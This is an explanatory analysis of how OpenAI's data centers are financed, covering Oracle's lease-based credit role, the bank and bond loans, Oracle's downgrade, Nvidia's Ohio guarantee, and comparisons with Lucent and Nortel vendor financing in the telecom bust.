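At OpenAI's earlier sites, Oracle leases the building from a developer, installs the computers and sells the computing capacity to OpenAI. Because Oracle is the tenant, OpenAI did not need a guarantor to satisfy the landlord. Lenders have committed about $77 billion to five such campuses in Texas, Wisconsin, Michigan and New Mexico without a guarantee from Nvidia or any other chip supplier. They relied on Oracle, which has an investment-grade credit rating and owes the rent whether or not OpenAI pays.

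### How Oracle's credit replaces OpenAI's

In *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan* (2025), Oracle executive Josh Pitcock says Oracle will be the tenant of the Michigan campus, run the data center and equip it for "our customer, OpenAI". The landlord is usually a company set up to own a single site. The investment firm Blue Owl typically created such companies for Oracle's largest projects, according to the Financial Times, as quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

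OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, Oracle pays rent to the landlord, and the landlord uses the rent to repay its lenders. *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke 2026) points out that if OpenAI's payments slowed, Oracle would still owe its own obligations in full. The lenders therefore have to judge whether Oracle can keep paying rent, while Oracle has to judge whether OpenAI can keep paying for computing.

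Oracle has promised its landlords more than Nvidia has promised SB Energy, because a tenant owes all the rent. But S&P now rates Oracle's credit seven steps below Nvidia's, at the bottom of investment grade. S&P also sees Oracle as more exposed to OpenAI than Amazon, Google and Microsoft are, since they could use spare data centers for their own businesses and have more money in reserve.

### The Texas and Wisconsin loans

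JPMorgan's loan for OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, was much smaller than the loans that came next. The bank agreed to lend more than $7 billion to the firms building the campus, and this completed the project's funding, according to Gardizy in *JPMorgan to Lend More Than $7 Billion For OpenAI Data Center*.

| Site | Debt | Lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | More than $7 billion | JPMorgan |
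| Shackelford County, Texas | $23.25 billion | Banks led by JPMorgan and MUFG |
| Wisconsin | $14.75 billion | Banks led by JPMorgan and MUFG |
| New Mexico | About $18 billion | About 20 banks |
| Saline Township, Michigan | $14 billion | PIMCO and other bond investors |

Vantage Data Centers is developing the Shackelford County and Wisconsin campuses. Bloomberg's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025) reported that in September 2025 banks and private lenders were competing for this kind of business, and several banks had already committed to the Texas loan. Amodeo's *Record US$38b debt sale nears for Oracle-tied data centres* reported that the two loans would last four years, with two possible one-year extensions, at an interest rate about 2.5 percentage points above a benchmark. On $38 billion, that margin is about $950 million a year. Vantage would pay only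 interest during construction and start repaying the loans once the sites were operating.

The loans fall due between late 2029 and late 2031, so Vantage will probably have to refinance much of the debt. New lenders will then reassess Oracle's credit.

The banks had trouble selling the loans to other lenders. In a deal of this size, the lead banks commit the whole amount and then sell parts of it, a process called syndication. JPMorgan and MUFG spent more than six months trying to syndicate the $38 billion, according to Tech Newsday's *Banks look to offload AI data centre debt*, which cites the Financial Times. Some banks reportedly tried to sell their portions at a discount to investors outside the banking system.

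Most accounts attribute the difficulty to concentrated exposure to Oracle. A bank limits how much it can lose on any one company, and loans to different developers count toward the same limit if Oracle pays the rent on all of them. eMarketer's *AI data centers prove a catch-22 for banks*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that many potential buyers of the debt could not take on more Oracle exposure, which left banks holding more of it than they wanted. A bank in this position might refuse a loan it considered sound.

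Banks also looked at significant risk transfers, in which a bank keeps a loan but pays outside investors to cover some of the losses if the borrower defaults. Those investors had concerns about the projects. Frank Benhamou of the investment firm Cheyne Capital considered the deals riskier than the usual risk transfers because they depend on a few operators and on construction that could fail or run far over budget, according to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*.

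### Blue Owl and the Michigan campus

On December 17, 2025, the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl would not fund Oracle's planned campus in Saline Township, Michigan. Blue Owl had been Oracle's main partner on its largest sites. It had been expected to arrange about $10 billion of financing and invest a significant amount of its own money, according to w.media's *Oracle scrambles to calm nerves after stocks fall* (2025).

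People close to the deal told the Financial Times that lenders had pushed for stricter lease and debt terms as investors grew uneasy about AI spending and Oracle's rising debt. Those terms made the project less profitable for Blue Owl than its earlier ones. Blue Owl also worried about construction delays, according to *Oracle's $10bn Michigan data centre in limbo* (2025). A source similarly told Reuters that Blue Owl found the leases less favorable than those in its other Oracle deals (*Oracle data center plan hit as Blue Owl walks from $10 billion*, Business Recorder, 2025).

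Oracle gave a different account the same day, saying that Related Digital, the site's developer, had chosen "the best equity partner from a competitive group of options" and that final negotiations were on schedule, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Says Blue Owl Not in Michigan Deal, Talks on Track* (2025). Michigan Public reported that one of the companies involved also denied that the project had financing problems.

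Both sides agreed that Blue Owl was not taking part, but disagreed about who had turned down whom. Oracle's statement did not address the lenders' reported demands. Oracle's shares fell 5.4 percent that day.

Later events support parts of both accounts. By late January, other investors had "balked at the risks", while Blackstone, another large investment firm, was considering lending to the project as well as buying a stake, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone Weighs Bigger Role for Oracle's Michigan Data Center* (2026). Bank of America was trying to raise $14 billion of debt. The deal closed on April 30, 2026, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the developer's law firm. Oracle was right that the campus would find backers, but arranging the debt took more than four months after Oracle said the equity talks were on schedule.

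### What PIMCO asked for

Related Digital and Blackstone's joint venture borrowed the full $14 billion through bonds that pay 7.5 percent interest and fall due in 2045, according to Paul Hastings (2026), the law firm for the banks that sold the bonds. PIMCO bought about $10 billion of them. The whole campus was to cost $16 billion, so bond investors supplied about 88 percent of the money.

PIMCO had been willing to lead the financing since late 2025, but only through long-term bonds that matched the length of Oracle's lease and paid a higher yield, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Bank of America and Related Digital first wanted cheaper, shorter-term debt with the right to repay it early. Some investors were interested, but banks had already lent billions of dollars for Oracle's sites, and some were struggling to sell the loans. Months later, Bank of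 America returned to PIMCO and accepted its main terms.

The borrower pays only interest for the first six years and then repays the debt over about 13 years, according to The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world's biggest bond fund*. Payments on $14 billion would be about $1.05 billion a year at first and then, if the later payments are equal, about $1.7 billion a year. Unlike Vantage, the Michigan landlord does not have to find new lenders a few years after the buildings open.

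The Next Web says PIMCO was needed because American banks were unwilling to fund the campus. It cites the brokerage TD Cowen, which reported that US banks were retreating from Oracle's projects because they doubted that demand for AI would last. This is an analyst's account of the banks' motives, whereas people involved mostly told the press about exposure limits and disagreements over terms. Both explanations could be true, since a bank with doubts about AI would have less reason to raise its limit for Oracle.

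The Next Web also describes the bonds as a loan against one building's income rather than against Oracle's creditworthiness. But that income is Oracle's rent, so repayment still depends largely on Oracle's credit. The bondholders have the campus as security, but few companies could replace Oracle as the tenant of a gigawatt site.

Borrowing with Oracle's support cost more than borrowing with Meta's. Michigan's rate was 7.50 percent, compared with the 6.58 percent investors had accepted on the Hyperion bonds six months earlier. On $14 billion, the extra 0.92 points cost about $129 million a year. Michigan's rate was closer to the 7.75 percent that TeraWulf paid for a site where Google provided a guarantee for Fluidstack. The market had changed between the deals, so the rates are not an exact comparison of the companies.

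Advisor Perspectives reports that the Michigan bonds had fallen to about 95 cents on the dollar by late July. A buyer at that price would earn about 8.1 percent a year if the borrower made every payment on time. The fall amounts to a paper loss of about $500 million on PIMCO's original $10 billion, although PIMCO will recover it if it holds the bonds to maturity and the borrower repays them in full.

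### A delay in New Mexico

Blue Owl remained involved in another Oracle site, Project Jupiter in New Mexico. About 20 banks agreed to lend roughly $18 billion for the site in November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). In September 2026, Oracle sent the developer, a Blue Owl company, a force majeure notice (a formal claim that events beyond a company's control may excuse or delay what it owes under a contract). Local officials had delayed permits for the site's power supply, according to Rao's *Oracle force majeure on US data center showcases AI infrastructure risks* (2026).

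Despite the notice, Oracle cannot end the lease under any circumstances, is responsible for securing power and must pay the debt costs, according to a person familiar with the contract cited in Reuters' *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data centre project over power delays* (2026). Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project, on which it earns 9 percent a year during development and expects about 11 percent after completion. A year's delay would therefore cost Blue Owl about $60 million in returns, while Oracle would keep paying the debt costs for a building it could not use.

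If this account is correct, Oracle bears most of the completion risk in New Mexico, as Meta does in Louisiana. The New Mexico banks are therefore better protected against delay than SB Energy's lenders in Ohio, as long as Oracle can pay. Oracle says the project is still on schedule to open in 2028, and Blue Owl says the notice does not change anyone's financial commitments.

The banks' debt has still lost value. On November 5, Bloomberg reported that a seller, later identified as the Dutch bank ING, was auctioning about $500 million of data center loans, including $25 million of the New Mexico debt. *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that ING had not confirmed the sale and that nobody had called the loans impaired. A bank might sell sound loans to reduce its exposure to one industry. Two weeks later, *AI Patient Zero* (2026), by the commentator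 Rod Dubitsky, cited reports that the New Mexico loan had traded at about 90 cents on the dollar. That price probably reflects the power delay, Oracle's weaker credit and the autumn sell-off in AI companies.

### Oracle's credit through 2026

| Date | Credit rating or market price |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Orders reach nearly $88 billion for $18 billion of Oracle bonds |
| November 2025 | Default insurance costs less than 0.6 percent a year |
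| Spring 2026 | S&P rates Oracle BBB and Moody's Baa2, both with negative outlooks |
| July 9, 2026 | S&P lowers its rating to BBB- with a stable outlook |
| November 12, 2026 | Default insurance costs about 3 percent a year |
| December 4, 2026 | Default insurance reaches a record 3.85 percent a year |

The date of the downgrade comes from 界面新闻's *标普下调甲骨文信用评级至"BBB-"，称AI基础设施投资加大信用风险* (2026), a Chinese report published on July 10, but 董's article gives the date as July 12. A stable outlook means S&P did not expect to change the rating again soon.

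S&P said it had underestimated how much Oracle would have to invest. Quirke reports that S&P now expects Oracle to spend about $42 billion more than its operations bring in during the fiscal year ending in May 2027, nearly twice its earlier forecast. Oracle's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative $5.4 billion in the first quarter, according to Ehsan. At that rate, the shortfall would be about $22 billion over a year, less than S&P forecasts, but construction spending is uneven, and Oracle's interest costs had already risen 55 percent to $1.4 billion for the quarter.

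Investors have become more pessimistic about Oracle than S&P is. On December 4, the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default rose about 0.2 points to a record, its bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47 percent, and its shares fell 7.8 percent, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters report. The shares fell after reports that OpenAI, Oracle's customer, had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20 percent.

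An insurance price can be converted into a rough chance of default:

Yearly chance of default ≈ insurance price ÷ share of the debt lost in a default

Traders often assume that lenders lose 60 percent of what they are owed in a default. On that assumption, an insurance price of 3.85 percent a year implies a yearly chance of default of about 6.4 percent, or roughly 27 percent over five years. This overstates the risk investors expect, because sellers of insurance also charge for uncertainty. But even half that risk would be high for a tenant whose rent has to support debt until 2045.

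S&P has kept Oracle's rating at BBB-, but some commentators think Oracle no longer deserves an investment-grade rating. Dubitsky argues that the rating is six steps too high and that OpenAI is in effect "renting" it. Koharki (2026) also disagrees with S&P in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*. One more downgrade would make Oracle's debt high-yield and force some funds to sell it.

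### How much more Oracle could take on

Oracle took on OpenAI's credit risk at these sites in exchange for a computing contract worth roughly $300 billion, and Oracle's shareholders and lenders now bear that risk. In November, OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of Oracle's $664 billion of contracted future revenue, by Dubitsky's figures. Oracle had committed about $300 billion to leases and equipment, on top of $135 billion of debt.

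Leasing the whole Ohio campus would have added an estimated $390 billion of rent over 20 years, more than doubling those commitments. The loans would also have been hard to arrange. The guaranteed Ohio buildings alone may need about $67 billion of debt, nearly as much as for all five Oracle campuses combined, and many lenders had already reached their limits for Oracle.

The Information reported Nvidia's proposed role a month before the July downgrade, so the downgrade did not cause the Ohio talks. By then, the banks had been struggling for months to sell Oracle's loans, which would have made another lease through Oracle difficult even at the old rating.

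Oracle has started to seek outside capital. On November 3, it priced a $20 billion sale of shares and bonds, and its managers have said that capital "does not all have to flow from Oracle's side", Ehsan reports. New shares give lenders more protection, but new bonds add to Oracle's debt. At the December yield, Oracle would pay a higher interest rate on a five-year loan than the Michigan landlord agreed in April to pay on a loan of nearly 20 years.

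## The charge of circular financing and the telecom precedent

At the Oracle campuses, the company that sells computing to OpenAI bears the risk that OpenAI won't pay. In Ohio, much of that risk falls on Nvidia, which will sell OpenAI its chips. Critics call this circular financing, meaning that a supplier funds or supports the customers whose purchases make up its own sales. They use the term for three different claims:

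- Nvidia's cash comes back to it as sales, because it invests in customers who spend the money on its chips.
- Nvidia's credit makes possible purchases that lenders would otherwise refuse to finance.
- Nvidia's support makes demand for AI look stronger than it is.

OpenAI receives no money from the Ohio guarantee, so the guarantee does not send Nvidia's cash in a circle. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI fits the charge of circular financing much better.

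The claim about credit fits the guarantee almost exactly. Nvidia says that AI laboratories often cannot get buildings on their own credit, and SB Energy agreed to lease these buildings only if Nvidia signed. But the guarantee does not pay for the chips. Nvidia estimates total spending at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, according to Hong, or $213 billion to $255 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts. OpenAI still has to find most of that money elsewhere.

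It is harder to judge whether the guarantee overstates demand. It cannot have inflated Nvidia's chip sales in 2026, because the first Ohio building opens in 2028. It may have inflated expectations of later sales, since Nvidia's forecast of roughly $600 billion in sales to OpenAI through 2030 includes chips for buildings that depend on the guarantee. Those sales will reflect real demand only if OpenAI's customers eventually pay it enough to cover the rent and the chips.

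### The critics and Nvidia's answer

Michael Burry became famous for predicting the American housing crash of 2008. He has criticized Nvidia since at least November 2025, and when the $250 billion talks became public in July 2026, he wrote "around and around we go", Constantin reported. After Nvidia disclosed the signed guarantee in its August quarterly report, he accused investors of "whistling past the graveyard", according to Webull. Burry was betting against Nvidia's shares and stood to gain if others agreed with him, though Nvidia has at least as strong an interest in the opposite view.

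Danni Hewson, an analyst at the investment platform AJ Bell, told Rooprai and Bautzer that investors were right to worry. But she thought some circular financing was inevitable in an industry with so few large companies, and that the real test was whether the investments earned a decent return.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has changed his defense as the sums have grown. In November 2025, he said that Nvidia had not yet paid out any money and that its planned investments were a "tiny percentage" of its revenue (Fortune, 2025). That answer is out of date, since the $30 billion investment in OpenAI alone equals about 14 percent of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue. When Nvidia announced the Ohio deal, it answered the question of whether the deal was circular with "No. OpenAI will pay the lease."

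Huang's answer is a good one to the claim that Nvidia is buying its own chips. Even if OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia would be paying the landlord, not funding new purchases by OpenAI. But OpenAI loses money, so some of its rent may come from investors, including Nvidia. The $30 billion would cover about three years of rent on the guaranteed buildings at SB Energy's average expected income. Huang's answer also doesn't address the claim about credit, because OpenAI could pay every bill on time and still have needed Nvidia's guarantee to get the lease.

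Morningstar sees the guarantees as sound business, arguing in a July note that they help Nvidia sell more equipment and develop the wider AI industry. It found no sign that demand was a "mirage", because AI use was growing exponentially and the companies that host AI seemed short of computing power.

Rental prices support this view. According to Nvidia, the hourly price of renting its H100, an older AI chip, for one year rose from about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. If customers had been buying chips that nobody needed, rents would probably have fallen. However, some renters are spending investors' money, so high rents show that computing is scarce, but not that AI users will pay its full cost. OpenAI's revenue from customers does not yet cover the company's costs.

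### The plan for $500 billion of outside capital

On August 10, a week before the Ohio signing, NVIDIA (2026) announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The partnerships are intended to raise more than $500 billion over time from outside investors to finance AI computing. Huang said he had approached only these six firms and that none had turned him down, according to Gillespie (2026). But the firms had signed only memorandums of understanding, and the partnerships still depended on final agreements.

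*Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an arrangement in which an independent company would borrow from investors, buy Nvidia's chips and other equipment, and lease the computing power to an AI company. The lease payments would repay the debt. Much of the money would come from insurers and retirement funds, which owe payments decades from now and want long-term income.

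Nvidia argues that the plan would remedy circular financing because the financial firms would decide for themselves whether each customer could pay. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley agreed that it eased the concern, since outsiders would provide most of the capital. Vivek Arya of Bank of America largely agreed, and added that lenders could move Nvidia's chips to another operator if a customer failed.

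Nvidia would keep some of the risk, because it may guarantee up to 25 percent of a project. If it guaranteed 25 percent of the full $500 billion, its exposure would be $125 billion, more than the Ohio cap. However, it plans to offer these guarantees only in some cases.

The order in which investors and Nvidia take losses could matter as much as the percentage. If a $10 billion project lost $2 billion after a default, Nvidia would pay the full $2 billion if its 25 percent covered the first losses, but only $500 million if it shared every loss in proportion. Nvidia has not announced which method the projects would use.

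Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called the support "in a certain sense, a price cut". Nvidia would be using its own profits to lower its customers' borrowing costs. An ordinary discount reduces revenue immediately, but Nvidia would bear most of the cost of this one only if the chips lost too much value.

Thompson was more worried about who would bear the other 75 percent, because many of the investors want safe investments. Burry had raised a similar objection in June about a company set up to supply 100,000 Nvidia chips to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to *Michael Burry Says NVIDIA Is Putting your Pension At Risk* (Jander, 2026), much of the risk in that deal went to an offshore insurer, and Burry argued that retirees might ultimately bear it.

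So the plan could reduce the risk to Nvidia's shareholders while increasing the risk to savers. Regulators have made this transfer of risk easier. In July, Hong reports, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded that certain data center debt falls outside the rules that require sponsors to keep part of the risk on debt they package for investors.

Savers' losses would depend largely on how long the chips keep earning money. *AI Bubble Is Ignoring Michael Burry's Fears* (Bryant, 2025) gives the chips a useful life of perhaps five years. NVIDIA replies that customers still rent its A100 chip, which it introduced in 2020. The law firm BCLP warns investors against treating a rack of chips like a toll road.

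None of this would release Nvidia from the Ohio guarantee. The guarantee covers the buildings and their power, while the outside investors would mainly finance computing equipment.

### Lucent's loans to Winstar

Critics often compare Nvidia with the companies that made telephone and internet equipment around 2000. Lucent Technologies was one of the largest. Many of its customers were young companies building networks with borrowed money, and Lucent lent them money to buy its equipment.

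Lucent's best-known borrower was Winstar, an American company building a broadband network. In October 1998, Lucent gave Winstar a $2 billion credit line for equipment and services. In return, Winstar agreed to make 65 percent of its purchases from Lucent in the first year and 70 percent after that, or pay a surcharge. *In re Winstar Communications* (Sloviter, 2009), a federal appeals court opinion, describes these terms. In this case the supplier's cash did return as sales, because Lucent lent Winstar the money to buy from Lucent.

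In May 2000, a group of banks lent Winstar $1.15 billion. Winstar used this and other outside money to repay the roughly $1.2 billion it owed Lucent. Lucent had passed its risk to other investors and could have stopped lending. Instead, to keep a good customer, it opened a second credit line that let Winstar borrow up to $1 billion at a time.

Relying on independent lenders to judge demand is risky. The banks had no equipment to sell, yet they lent to Winstar less than a year before it failed.

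Winstar filed for bankruptcy on April 18, 2001. It owed Lucent $700 million and sued it for $10 billion, claiming that Lucent had caused the bankruptcy by breaking its promise to lend, according to Treasury & Risk (2001).

After hearing 39 witnesses over 21 days, the bankruptcy court found in *Shubert v. Lucent Technologies Inc* (Rosenthal, 2005) that what began as a partnership had turned into bullying by the larger company. Lucent had used the threat to stop lending to make Winstar buy equipment long before it was needed, and some that was never needed. Some of the equipment Winstar paid for was still in Lucent's own facilities. The court concluded that Lucent had used Winstar to inflate its own revenue.

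The court ordered Lucent to return $188.2 million that Winstar had paid it four months before the bankruptcy. The money came from a loan Winstar had received from Siemens, one of Lucent's competitors. The judge also found that Winstar's conduct had at times been at least as questionable as Lucent's. In a separate civil complaint, the SEC (2005) alleged that Lucent employees had concealed side agreements with customers and that a Winstar officer had helped a Lucent employee disguise the terms of a software sale.

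No comparable evidence has emerged that Nvidia forced OpenAI to buy chips it did not need. Nvidia's exclusive right to supply the guaranteed buildings is stricter than Winstar's 70 percent quota, but it does not require OpenAI to install a certain number of chips. Lucent also had more power over its customer because Winstar needed new loans every few months. Nvidia has agreed to most of its support in advance, although its option to guarantee the rest of the campus gives it some influence over OpenAI.

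### The losses at Lucent and Nortel

At the peak of customer financing in 2000, Lucent had committed $8.1 billion as of September, including $6.7 billion of loans and $1.4 billion of guarantees, according to Lucent Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2001). Its Canadian rival Nortel had committed $5.2 billion at the end of that year. Customers of both companies had drawn only part of the money.

| | Lucent, fiscal 2001 | Nortel, 2001 |
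|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $21.3 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Fall in revenue from the previous year | 26% | 37% |
| Net loss | $16.2 billion | $27.3 billion |
| Charges for bad debts and customer financing | $2.2 billion | At least $767 million |

The Register's *Nortel in black pit of despair* (2002) reports Nortel's revenue and net loss, and Tech Monitor reports its $767 million charge. Three projects, including those for Winstar and the Australian phone company One.Tel, accounted for about $1.3 billion of Lucent's charges.

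Bad loans caused only a small part of Lucent's direct losses. Its charges for them equaled about 12 percent of its $19 billion operating loss, while restructuring and asset write-downs came to $10.2 billion. But the loans also did indirect harm, because they had raised sales during the boom and encouraged Lucent to expand for demand that did not last. Nvidia could face the same problem, since a slump in chip sales might cost it more than the Ohio guarantee.

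Both equipment makers had planned to pass their loans to customers on to outside investors. Nortel Networks' *Form 10-K* reports that Nortel did this regularly in 1999 and 2000, but that lenders became less willing to take on the loans in 2001 as the economy weakened and the credit ratings of Nortel and its customers fell. Nortel had to keep more of the risk just as its customers began to default.

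This is the most useful precedent for Nvidia's $500 billion plan. If outside investors withdrew in a slump, Nvidia would have to choose between supporting customers itself and losing their orders. When Nvidia announced the plan, banks had already struggled to sell their loans for Oracle's data centers, and AI shares fell sharply a few months later.

### Nvidia's guarantees compared with Lucent's loans

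| | Lucent, September 2000 | Nvidia, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and guarantees for customers | $8.1 billion | $118 billion |
| Main form of support | Loans | Guarantees |
| Support as a share of yearly revenue | 28% | 25%, at the latest quarter's rate |
| Cash from operations | −$0.7 billion in fiscal 2000 | $74.4 billion in six months to July |
| Operating profit per dollar of revenue | 8 cents | 67 cents |

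Nvidia's guarantees are almost as large relative to its sales as Lucent's customer financing was. The comparison leaves out Nvidia's investments in its customers and the computing capacity it has promised to rent from them, so its total support is larger.

Nvidia can absorb a loss much more easily than Lucent could. Lucent's operations used up cash even in fiscal 2000, a profitable year. If its costs had stayed the same, an 8 percent fall in revenue would have wiped out its operating profit. Nvidia's revenue would have to fall by two-thirds to wipe out its own, although it might also have to write off supplies it could no longer use.

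By September 2001, Lucent had set aside reserves for about 70 percent of the $3 billion its customers had drawn. Losing the same share of the $105 billion Ohio cap would cost Nvidia about $74 billion, slightly less than its operating profit in the latest quarter.

A guarantee is also safer than a loan in the early years. Lucent's money was at risk as soon as a customer borrowed it, whereas Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults, and then only the shortfall and certain running costs. Lucent also recorded revenue from equipment that its own loans had financed, as long as it considered repayment probable. In Ohio, Nvidia can record a chip sale only after OpenAI or its financiers have arranged to pay for the chips.

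In other respects, Nvidia has taken the greater risk. Lucent's customer loans ran for one to ten years, while the Ohio guarantees may last for 20. Nortel could reduce or withdraw its lending commitments when customers failed to meet the conditions for borrowing. The published Ohio contract does not let Nvidia withdraw if OpenAI's finances weaken, and lenders would not value the guarantee if it did. Nvidia's risk is also concentrated in one customer, since OpenAI accounts for $105 billion of the $118 billion.

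OpenAI is a stronger customer than most of the companies Lucent and Nortel financed. Many of those companies were start-ups without earnings or credit histories, according to GlobalCapital's *Vendors Escaping Bludgeoned Leap Paper*. OpenAI has no earnings either, but it has about $50 billion of annualized revenue. Rent on the guaranteed buildings would take roughly a fifth of that. Its much larger computing commitments elsewhere are a risk because they depend on growth that paused in the autumn.

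Burry himself compares Nvidia to Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic. Cisco also lent money to customers that failed, including $103 million to Convergent Communications. It lost money in fiscal 2001 but was profitable again the next year. Dubach writes in *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter* that Cisco's shares, which peaked in March 2000, took more than two decades to recover. Nvidia's finances look much more like Cisco's than Lucent's. If the comparison holds, Nvidia's shareholders face more risk than the lenders who rely on its guarantee. The comparison is imperfect even for shareholders, because Cisco's shares cost about 200 times its expected yearly earnings in 2000, while Dubach puts Nvidia's at less than 40 times.

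### Whether the assets found other users

The telecom companies built far more capacity than they could sell. They spent $35 billion in two years laying 100 million miles of optical fiber, but only 5 percent was in use after the boom, according to The American Prospect, citing The New York Times. AI computing, by contrast, was scarce in 2026, with rents rising and companies competing for power. But the telecom glut became obvious only after companies had laid the fiber, and the Ohio buildings will not start opening until 2028.

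More than 60 telecom companies failed between 2001 and 2003, and other companies bought their networks and eventually put the unused fiber to work, according to TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses*. This did little for the original lenders, who had to accept slump prices. Nortel had extended $150 million of credit to NETtel Communications, but the highest bid for NETtel's assets in bankruptcy was $21.4 million, eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reported. Even if Nortel had received the whole bid, it would have recovered only 14 cents per dollar of credit.

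Fiber could sit unused for years and still be valuable, but AI chips would lose much of their value in that time. The Ohio guarantee covers the longer-lasting part of the campus. A building with a working power connection could still attract a tenant after sitting empty for several years, though it might need new cooling and electrical equipment for newer chips.

If demand for the buildings came late, it would help SB Energy more than Nvidia. Under the published terms, Nvidia can delay choosing a remedy for only about a year after verifying a default. If OpenAI left in 2032 and nobody wanted the buildings until 2040, Nvidia would probably have paid for the shortfall years earlier, and SB Energy would apparently keep the new rent.
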